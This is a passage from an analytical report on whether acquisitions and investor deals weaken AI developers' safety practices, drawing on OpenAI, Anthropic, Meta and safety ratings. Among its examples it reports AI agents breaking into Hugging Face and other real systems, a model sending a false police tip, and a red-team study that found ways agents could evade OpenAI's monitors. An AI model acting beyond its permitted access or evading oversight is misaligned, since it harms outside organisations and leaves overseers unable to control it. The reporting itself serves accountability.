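The buyer's record might help predict what happens next, as it did with hospitals. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries to SpaceX workers, including amputations and one death. Some employees blamed a lax safety culture and Musk's sense of urgency. The company has defended its record and says it trains staff extensively. The injuries are only a limited reason for concern, because injuries at work can be a poor guide to other dangers, as Texas City showed, and because Musk had been in charge of xAI's safety practices since the start.

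### Deals that leave the product behind

After a licence-and-hire deal, it can be unclear who is responsible for the start-up's product. According to *Book review*, Suleyman was the DeepMind leader most in favour of an ethics board. He later co-founded Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired him and most of Inflection's staff and paid for a licence to its models.

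Inflection was one of seven companies that promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models before release. The promise still applied to Inflection after the deal, but most of the people who could do the testing now worked for Microsoft. Microsoft had made the same promise for its own models and had no responsibility for Inflection's chatbot, Pi. The loss of staff probably did little harm, because Inflection switched to selling AI to businesses and stopped competing to build the most capable models. It would have been more serious at a start-up that kept developing dangerous models with few staff.

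Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that the hiring legally counted as a merger, and then cleared it. Structuring the deal as a hiring therefore did not put it beyond the reach of regulators in every country. But the authority was assessing competition, and nobody was required to review what would happen to the product's safety.

In August 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its two founders, who had worked at Google before. Character.AI kept running its chatbots, which play fictional characters and had many teenage users. Two months later Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of the chatbots. Google said it had never designed or managed the app. In May 2025 a judge allowed her claims against Google to go ahead, and in January 2026 the companies agreed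 to settle.

The boy died six months before the deal, so the founders' departure cannot have contributed to his death. The settlement set no precedent, so companies still do not know whether hiring a start-up's leaders can make them liable for the product those leaders built. In Shavell's analysis, making Google liable would reduce risk only to the extent that Google could control what Character.AI did. A licence gives much less control than ownership, so liability might lead large companies to keep further away from the products of start-ups whose leaders they hire.

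Character.AI's safety practices improved after its founders left. In late 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The deal did not prevent this improvement, but the obvious reason for it is lawsuits and pressure from politicians, which would have had much the same effect if the founders had stayed.

Meta's arrangement with Scale AI in June 2025 was the largest of the three. Meta agreed to invest about $14 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta, according to Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*. The article also describes tension between the new arrivals and Meta's longer-serving AI researchers, some of whom threatened to resign and a few of whom had already left. After a deal, the buyer can therefore lose some of its own experienced people, as well as the start-up's.

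It is harder to find out what happened to the safety staff at these start-ups, because news reports concentrate on founders and famous researchers. Safety staff whom the buyer does not hire have little reason to stay. Siegel Singh writes that investors and selected staff benefit first from such deals, while the remaining employees are usually left behind financially. A tester whose shares have lost most of their value may soon look for another job, and a start-up without its leaders will struggle to recruit a replacement. Buyers continue to make deals of this kind. In March 2026, Meta hired the team behind Dreamer, a start-up that helps people build AI agents, on terms that repaid Dreamer's investors (Bloomberg, *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer*, 2026).

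### Buying the testers

Large companies have also bought firms that test AI for others, or hired their staff. Virtue AI sold software that attacks a company's AI system to find weaknesses, and other software that blocks harmful behaviour while the system runs. In June 2026 Meta hired three of Virtue AI's founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, and other members of the team, on undisclosed terms. Leiphone's *Why Virtue AI?* reports that at least one other company had also shown interest in buying the firm.

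A memo to Meta's staff said that keeping its systems safe was "foundational" as it built more capable agents, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Of the three founders, Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Koyejo to the head of FAIR, Meta's fundamental research group.

Just over three months later, Meta let the Virtue employees go. Its spokesman blamed clashing work styles and told Gold (2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*) that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". He said Meta Superintelligence Labs remained focused on safety.

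Meta's explanation is plausible. Weber and Camerer's experiment and Kim's study of start-up employees both give reason to expect trouble in the early months, though most of the employees Kim studied stayed for more than a year. But it is only one side's account, and the founders may, for example, have wanted more say over Meta's products than Meta would give them. Jeon (2026) notes in *Meta Dismisses AI Safety Experts Three Months after Hiring Them* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks developers themselves should decide how fast to go. That view is about regulation, and no evidence connects it to the dismissals.

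Meta gained safety staff in June and lost them again by October, so its safety practices may have ended up about where they would have been without the deal. The deal may have done more harm outside Meta. Virtue had worked for Anthropic, OpenAI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. After Meta's hires, those customers could no longer rely on Virtue as an outside tester. Measures of safety at Meta do not include this loss, which is a reason to look at the whole industry when a buyer takes over a supplier of safety work.

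Scale AI raised a similar problem, because it also published rankings of leading models from Meta and its rivals. If Scale ranked a Meta model first after the investment, Meta's competitors would have good reason to doubt the ranking, even if it was honest, and might refuse to give Scale early access to their next models. Scale would then know less about the field, even if nobody had pressured it.

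A buyer that does not develop leading models has less of a conflict of interest. In 2024, the network equipment company Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, another firm that tests AI systems. Cisco has no leading chatbot, so developers have less reason to worry about sharing their models with it. But Cisco may direct the testers towards whatever its business customers will pay for, such as preventing data leaks, and away from rarer and more serious dangers.

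Bringing testers inside a developer gives them better access to its models but makes them more dependent on it financially. Employees can examine a model while it is still in training, see the data and talk to the people who built it, whereas an outside firm often gets a nearly finished product and a short deadline. Outside testers are not fully independent, since developers pay their fees and control their access. But a firm with ten clients of equal size would lose only 10 per cent of its income if one left over an unwelcome report, while a tester employed by the developer could lose all of hers. The Boeing employees who certified aircraft on behalf of the regulator were in a similar position.

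## AI developers with strategic investors: OpenAI and Anthropic

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has sold itself to a larger company, but both have taken billions of dollars from strategic investors. Both have also changed their safety practices several times, often within months of a large deal. An investor may have pressed for a change, competition may have forced it, or the developer may have outgrown its earlier arrangements. Timing rarely shows which explanation is right, because developers tend to raise the most money when they are growing fastest and competing hardest. Emails, contracts and testimony are better evidence because they can show that an investor asked for a change.

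### OpenAI's deals and safety record

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could pay investors a limited profit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified in 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

| Date | Money and control | Safety |
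|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion | |
| 2021 | Microsoft agrees to invest up to $2 billion more | |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion more | |
| July 2023 | | OpenAI promises a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team |
| November 2023 | The board dismisses Altman, then reinstates him | |
| 2024 | Investors put in $6.6 billion, on condition that OpenAI restructures | Two safety teams close and many safety researchers leave |
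| 2025 | SoftBank leads a round with a similar condition; OpenAI recapitalises in October | |
| July 2026 | OpenAI is preparing to list its shares | OpenAI puts safety and research under one executive; its AI agents break into Hugging Face |
| August to October 2026 | | OpenAI pauses some training twice and dismisses three safety researchers |

### What Microsoft asked for

Most of the direct evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accuses the company of abandoning its non-profit mission and Microsoft of helping it to do so. According to GeekWire, which examined more than 200 documents from the case, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and received a commercial licence to its technology in return for its first $1 billion. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it could block major decisions, such as a merger or a change of structure, on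 its own. These decisions needed the consent of investors who had put in most of the money, and Microsoft had put in 85 per cent.

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected the company to earn more from OpenAI's spending on Microsoft's cloud service than from its share of OpenAI's profits. Microsoft therefore gained when use of OpenAI's models grew. By 2026 it had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship, according to testimony reported by Quartz.

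In 2022 Microsoft apparently demanded that OpenAI meet a revenue target. Mira Murati, then a vice-president at OpenAI, testified that the goal cited most often at the company that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wanted OpenAI to reach this figure before Microsoft invested up to $10 billion more. OpenAI expanded its sales effort in response. In January 2023 Nadella told Altman that he would like OpenAI to start charging for ChatGPT sooner rather than later.

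Murati was repeating what Altman said Microsoft had said, so the evidence for the revenue target is second-hand. The messages and testimony that GeekWire describes contain no comparable evidence that Microsoft asked for less testing, fewer safety staff or the early release of a new model. Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits to support his case and would probably have used such a request if they had found one. A trial report carried by Techyes also notes that Microsoft rarely appeared as a decision-maker in the messages shown to the jury.

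Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory implies that a revenue target can draw effort away from safety even if nobody mentions safety. Yet OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting its GPT-4 model before releasing it in March 2023, and some of that work took place in the year of the target. The target may still have shortened the testing.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model was very dangerous, but she wanted OpenAI to have processes that people reliably followed before its models became more powerful. A developer has less power to delay a release when an investor already has a copy of the model and a product to put it in. But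 a distributor that owned no shares could have done the same thing, so Microsoft's licence to use the model probably mattered more than its investment.

### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors were also concerned about safety protocols, according to California Insider. Two of them later testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. The board's power to dismiss the chief executive, even if investors objected, was OpenAI's main protection against commercial pressure.

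Within a day, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they had not yet received. Staff could therefore leave without giving up much money, and most of them threatened to do so. Four days after dismissing Altman, the board agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

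During the negotiations, Altman asked Microsoft's executives about possible new directors. According to GeekWire's report on the messages, Nadella objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, and testified that he did so because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of his suggestions had a background in safety, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem. GeekWire also reported his testimony that the board could have ignored his views. The board was formally free to ignore them, but it had just seen that Microsoft could hire away most of the company.

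The episode is direct evidence that an investor with no vote helped reverse a board decision and choose the board's new members. It is weaker evidence of an effect on safety, because the directors never published a specific safety complaint and the staff had their own reasons for wanting Altman back. The new board later added Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who leads its safety committee.

Competition also influenced Microsoft. The American Bazaar reports that Nadella feared OpenAI employees would leave en masse, and that he said in a deposition that the worst outcome would have been for them to join Microsoft's competitors. If Microsoft had owned no part of OpenAI, another large company might have made a similar offer. After the crisis, Microsoft took a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

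### The departures of 2024

OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, whose job was to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). He also said that his team had been struggling to get enough computing power, as Lawfare reports. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its research groups, and Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

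Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to 16. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for AGI, resigned in October 2024, and the company disbanded his team. Brundage said he wanted more freedom to publish.

OpenAI's growth does not explain these losses well, because the company was hiring quickly while this group shrank. Growth might explain some of the anger over computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If that total was 100 units and the company had 400 a year later, the team was still entitled to only 20 units, or 5 per cent of the new total. But Leike's complaint was more serious, because he said the shortage was holding up crucial research.

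Safety research probably competed mainly with customers for those processors. In January 2023 Altman told Nadella that OpenAI had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Any processor used for safety research was unavailable to serve them. Interconnects argues that OpenAI could no longer keep the promise once its capital needs and competition grew.

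Microsoft may have made the shortage worse, because OpenAI could not freely buy computing power from other cloud companies. But Nadella testified that Microsoft had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams to supply OpenAI. Without the investment, OpenAI might have had far less. No published document or testimony shows an investor asking OpenAI to give the Superalignment team less computing power.

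### Money that depended on a new structure

Investors asked for changes in who controlled OpenAI. Those in the $6.6 billion round of October 2024 could reportedly reclaim their money if the company did not restructure within two years. GeekWire reports that SoftBank's round could not go ahead unless OpenAI completed its recapitalisation by the end of 2025, and that the recapitalisation needed Microsoft's approval.

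Twelve former OpenAI employees, most of whom had worked on safety research or policy, asked the court in Musk's case to consider their arguments against the plan. They believed the mission depended on the non-profit being in control. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his savings was in OpenAI stock, so he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025 was a compromise. The non-profit became a minority shareholder but kept the power to appoint the company's directors, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions. Microsoft received 27 per cent of the company, with no limit on its returns.

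The new terms also weakened a power that the board might have used for safety. Under the earlier contract, Microsoft would have lost access to later models if the board declared that OpenAI had built AGI. An independent panel must now make any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 either way. In the same deal, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business. Six days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon, which made it less dependent on Microsoft as a supplier.

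### Reorganising safety before a share listing

By June 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had closed another team, Mission Alignment, in February. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned the same week, warning that advertising in ChatGPT could lead to users being manipulated.

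*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. Safety researchers may find it easier to influence a model during training if they share a boss with the people building it. But that boss now also has to meet research goals, and may be slower to side with a safety team when its concerns conflict with those goals. OpenAI had made a similar change less than two years earlier, when it was not about to list its shares, so the listing is unlikely to fully explain this one.

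The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe, and had divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that nobody disputes that the work was divided. The disagreement is about whether what remains is still a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

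The change went less far than BP's break-up of Amoco's central process safety group, because these research leaders still report to the head of safety. But each specialist at OpenAI might assume that another is responsible for a risk that spans more than one subject, such as a model that breaks into a laboratory's computers to find out how to make a pathogen.

Constantin's article also reports that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its share offering. If that is accurate, it is the most direct link between raising money and reorganising safety at OpenAI. But the account comes from a newspaper report that OpenAI disputes, and it does not indicate that an investor or a bank asked for the change. OpenAI could instead have given each kind of risk its own expert because the company had grown and had many products. The team had also been unstable for years. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI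 Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that its first leader, Aleksander Mądry, moved to another job and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later stepped down.

### The dismissals and Robinson's essay

In late September or early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

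The researchers gave a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He said the company dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had punished the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. They also warned that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

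An outsider cannot tell whose account is right without knowing what the dismissed employees shared. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could be valuable to a rival or a hacker. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who explains that California protects employees who report to the government or within their company, but generally not those who go to private groups. The dismissals may therefore have been lawful, but they may still have made staff less willing to talk to outside evaluators. Neither side has said that an investor was involved.

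David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned at about the same time. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that the company's race from one launch to the next left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI released products, looked for problems and then improved its safeguards. Robinson thought this method guaranteed occasional failures, and that the failures were getting bigger as models improved. He wanted AI developers to take precautions like those at nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices.

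Robinson's complaint about the pace of launches points more to competition than to pressure from any one investor. Growth may have contributed too. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that, after three and a half years, he was among the longest-serving employees. With so many newer employees, OpenAI would have struggled to keep the shared habits of its early years even without Microsoft's investment.

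### Pauses, safety cases and monitoring

OpenAI also strengthened several safety practices while it was preparing to go public. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company now prepares safety cases and reviews each model before staff can use it, and again before release.

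METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test of how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. Two researchers found several ways an agent could avoid the monitors, and found that OpenAI was not monitoring any reinforcement learning when the test began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to evaluations of its most capable models and to all of their reinforcement learning.

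The pauses are hard to reconcile with the idea that investors always push for speed, since an eleven-day halt delays future products. They might even have pleased investors. Nolan reports that after the break-in at Hugging Face, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation. Shares in a company whose models keep hacking other organisations are also hard to sell. Still, Robinson could fairly reply that OpenAI made most of these improvements after something had already gone wrong.

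### Anthropic's suppliers and their contracts

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction. Anthropic then took money from the same kind of investor.

| Date | Money and control | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Amazon starts to invest | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| February 2026 | A funding round values Anthropic at $380 billion | Anthropic weakens its promise to pause; the head of its Safeguards Research team resigns |
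| April 2026 | Google commits up to $40 billion, most of it conditional | |
| July to October 2026 | Anthropic prepares its share offering | Anthropic discloses that its models have acted on real outside systems |
| November 2026 | Anthropic lists its shares | |

Amazon invested about $8 billion in Anthropic over several instalments (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*) and has since invested more. A contract limits Google's stake to 15 per cent. Neither investor has much voting power, but Anthropic has agreed to pay them and Microsoft $269 billion for computing power (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Cloud marketplaces also brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option*). An investor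 that disliked one of Anthropic's safeguards could therefore threaten its sales as well as its supply of computing power.

Google's 2026 commitment comes closest to a direct commercial demand. Google promised $10 billion immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Google can tie the $30 billion to revenue, but Anthropic redacted the targets in the contracts it filed (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026). Microsoft's $100 million target for OpenAI was a similar request, and both give the developer a reason to release models sooner.

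Google also competes with Anthropic. If Anthropic delayed a model to run more tests, Google would lose a little on its Anthropic shares and on cloud sales, but its own Gemini models might gain customers. Google therefore has less reason than an ordinary shareholder to want Anthropic to hurry.

No public evidence shows Amazon, Google or any other investor asking Anthropic to change a safety policy, a test or a release date. This absence is weaker evidence than the same absence at OpenAI. Musk's lawsuit made private messages between OpenAI and Microsoft public, but most of what is known about Anthropic's investors comes from documents that Anthropic had to file and could partly redact.

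### The weaker promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its framework for handling dangerous models. Earlier versions committed the company to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened this promise by removing the commitment to stop unilaterally. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also strengthens public safety reporting by adding regular risk reports.

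Anthropic gave competition as its reason. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that promises by one company made little sense if its competitors were racing ahead. The company also argued that some of the strongest safeguards would need government help. It takes a similar position in the prospectus for its share offering. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its premises but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

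This explanation is plausible but also convenient, since a company would be unlikely to announce that it had weakened a safety promise to please shareholders. The revision came in the same month as a large funding round. Investors might reasonably worry about a company that had promised to stop developing its main product, but no document shows that they raised this concern. Anthropic is also partly responsible for the competition, because it is one of the companies setting the pace. It had repeatedly said it did not want to contribute to an arms race, according to Interconnects.

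Growth had made Anthropic's old promise to pause more expensive to keep. A pause that would have delayed a small research company by a few months might now cost Anthropic billions of dollars in revenue while it continued to pay for computing power. Outside investment paid for much of that growth, so investors may have contributed to the change without asking for it. But at about the same time, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and lost government business, which suggests that it did not base every decision on revenue.

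Intelligibberish reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research team, resigned that month, warning that the world was in peril. He did not publicly accuse an investor of anything, and one resignation is little evidence about a whole company.

### Incidents and the share offering

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed for a share offering. Over the next four months it disclosed a series of embarrassing incidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

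In July, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Preparing to sell shares gave Anthropic reasons both to hide such incidents and to disclose them. Bad news can lower the share price, but investors can sue a company that conceals serious risks. The prospectus contained about 90 pages on risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks it plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, so that the company would look as normal as possible to investors. His criticism concerns what Anthropic wrote and does not establish that the company has started to test its models less.

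The offering also reduced the amount of financing that depended on Anthropic meeting targets. Zinner reports that Google bought $10 billion of stock and AMD bought $2.5 billion, and that both purchases counted towards conditional financing the companies had already promised. Google's remaining conditional financing fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the whole sale, so missing Google's targets would matter much less. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that a listing would make Anthropic less reliant on Google and Amazon but add pressure from other shareholders.

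Anthropic's debts may matter more than either. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9 per cent annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter instead of paying in cash. If it left $10 billion of notes unpaid for five years, it would owe about $15.6 billion. Notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period carry 13 per cent, which would raise that total to about $19 billion.

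Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. The company is not short of cash, and Mowshowitz calculates that its operations brought in more than they cost in the first half of 2026. But if Anthropic held back a model for more tests and lost many customers to a competitor, it would still have to make its payments for chips. It would then have a strong reason to release the model early, even if none of its investors had asked it to.

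## Comparing AI developers by ownership

It is hard to separate the effects of a developer's deals from everything else in its history. Safety ratings allow comparisons between developers because they score many of them on the same questions at about the same time. If new owners weaken safety practices, acquired developers should tend to score lower than the others.

### Two ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the broader of two recent ratings. The July 2026 edition covers nine developers and 37 indicators in six domains, from testing for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public sources and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the developers from A to F in the domains they knew best, and each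 expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored only the safety frameworks that 12 developers had published, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider", and the maximum score is 100 per cent.

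| Developer | Ownership in June 2026 | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investor-backed (listed in November) | 2.66 (C+) | 34% |
| OpenAI | Investor-backed, controlled by a non-profit | 2.28 (C) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary, bought in 2014 | 2.01 (C) | 20% |
| Meta | Publicly listed, founder-controlled | 1.32 (D+) | 21% |
| Z.ai | Publicly listed | 0.88 (D-) | No framework |
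| Alibaba Cloud | Subsidiary, created by its parent | 0.87 (D-) | No framework |
| xAI | Subsidiary, bought in February 2026, founder-controlled | 0.65 (F) | 16% (before the purchase) |
| DeepSeek | Founder-controlled | 0.47 (F) | No framework |
| Mistral | Investor-backed | 0.33 (F) | No framework |

Neither ranking follows ownership. Investor-backed developers rank both first and last in the index, and they do so for the frameworks too, with Anthropic first and Cohere last at 8 per cent. In the index, the three investor-backed developers average 1.76 and the three subsidiaries 1.18, but these averages depend heavily on single companies. The investor-backed average would be 2.47 without Mistral, and the subsidiary average would be 0.76 without Google DeepMind.

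The four highest-ranked developers have also all weakened earlier promises to pause development, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports. They are a subsidiary, a listed company and two developers that took outside investment without being acquired. A cause common to all four, such as competition, explains this better than a change of owner at any one of them.

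### Published documents and conduct

Developers earn points for published documents in both ratings, and Stelling and colleagues score nothing else. xAI promised in its framework to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, and breaking the promise did not lower its score.

This method can also penalise a subsidiary when its parent company puts governance rules in another document. Google DeepMind scored 11 per cent for risk governance, compared with 49 per cent for Anthropic, partly because DeepMind's framework says little about who makes decisions. A separate Google report describes the council that reviews releases, but the researchers did not count that report.

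The Future of Life Institute's index takes more account of conduct. Its reviewers considered safety incidents, the models' results on safety tests and how companies had treated whistleblowers. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. But the institute relies mainly on public information, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture.

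Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. The five developers that answered it ranked in the top five. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Perhaps careful companies are also more open, or perhaps they used the survey to describe good practices that other companies kept private. In either case, answering the survey separates high scores from low ones much better than ownership does.

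Another indicator measures ownership itself, by whether a company's legal structure lets it put safety before profit. Reviewers received only one line of evidence about Google DeepMind's structure, which described it as a for-profit company and part of Google. Any link between ownership and scores is therefore partly built into the index. The effect seems small. Leaving out the whole governance domain and converting the other letter grades back into numbers reduces Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind from about 0.6 points to 0.5. The order of the nine developers stays the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud tie.

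The index also allows a before-and-after comparison for xAI, which SpaceX bought between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and its grade dropped from D to F. DeepSeek's grade fell by the same amount, though nobody had bought it. The institute had also added an indicator for serious incidents, and reviewers criticised xAI for the sexualised images that users made with Grok, a scandal that began before the purchase. xAI also failed to answer the survey for the first time. The new ownership could have caused this, but it would be evidence that xAI had become less open, not that it tested its models less.

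### How much so few developers can prove

Only two of the nine developers in the index, Google DeepMind and xAI, were bought by another company. They rank third and seventh, so their average position is fifth, the middle of the ranking.

A few more acquisitions would not help much. Suppose a rating covered eight developers, four acquired and four not, and all four acquired ones came last. There are

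8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

ways to place four acquired developers among eight positions. If ownership had no effect and every order were equally likely, this result would have a chance of 1 in 70. A researcher who would have been equally interested to find the acquired developers in the top four places has to count that result too, which makes the chance 2 in 70, or about 0.03. That is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

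A single exception would make the result statistically insignificant. If the highest-ranked acquired developer came fourth instead of fifth, just ahead of one independent developer, two of the 70 arrangements would be at least as lopsided. Counting both directions gives four arrangements, which raises the probability to 0.057. An exception higher up the ranking would weaken the result further. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because an analyst can choose between ratings, domains and ways of classifying a company such as xAI, and one of those choices might produce a neat split by luck.

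### Other differences between developers

Even a perfect split by ownership would not prove that ownership was the cause, because developers with different owners also differ in other ways, such as age. The three developers that received failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were the only ones of the nine founded in 2023. Young companies may not have had time to build safety teams and write policies, whoever owns them.

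Founders matter too. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over its direction, so the company's high score may reflect their priorities more than its share structure. Musk controlled xAI before and after SpaceX bought it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues), which scores what developers disclose about their models, gave xAI 14 points out of 100 before the purchase, tying it for last place.

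A developer's country affects what it publishes. Chinese developers deal with regulators through filings and security assessments, and have less reason to publish a voluntary framework. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the Chinese developers' grades largely reflected this system. Comparing Google DeepMind with Alibaba Cloud would therefore show more about the effects of regulation than the effects of being a subsidiary.

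Business model and size also influence disclosure. Wan and colleagues found that developers selling mainly to businesses were considerably more transparent than those selling mainly to consumers. The top three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell to businesses and averaged 78 points. A developer that switched to business customers after a deal might publish more for that reason alone. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports also scored much higher. A large company can more easily spare staff to prepare a report, although Writer and AI21 Labs are small and also scored well.

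Among the nine developers in the index, no pair matches on founder, country, age, size and business model and differs only in ownership.

### A study that could be run

A better study would apply the difference-in-differences method over several years to more developers than the index covers. Stelling and colleagues list 12 developers with safety frameworks and six more that promised one but had not published it, and researchers could add smaller start-ups. With 20 developers, ten of them acquired, even if two of the acquired developers ranked in the better half, the probability of a split at least that uneven arising by chance, in either direction, would be only about 0.02.

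The deals should be staggered, meaning that they happen in different years. If testing gets shorter after each deal, whether in 2027, 2029 or 2031, a single event such as a rival's product launch cannot explain all the falls. But the researchers have to choose the comparison group carefully, as this invented example of days spent testing each model shows:

| | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
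| Developer A, bought in 2027 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
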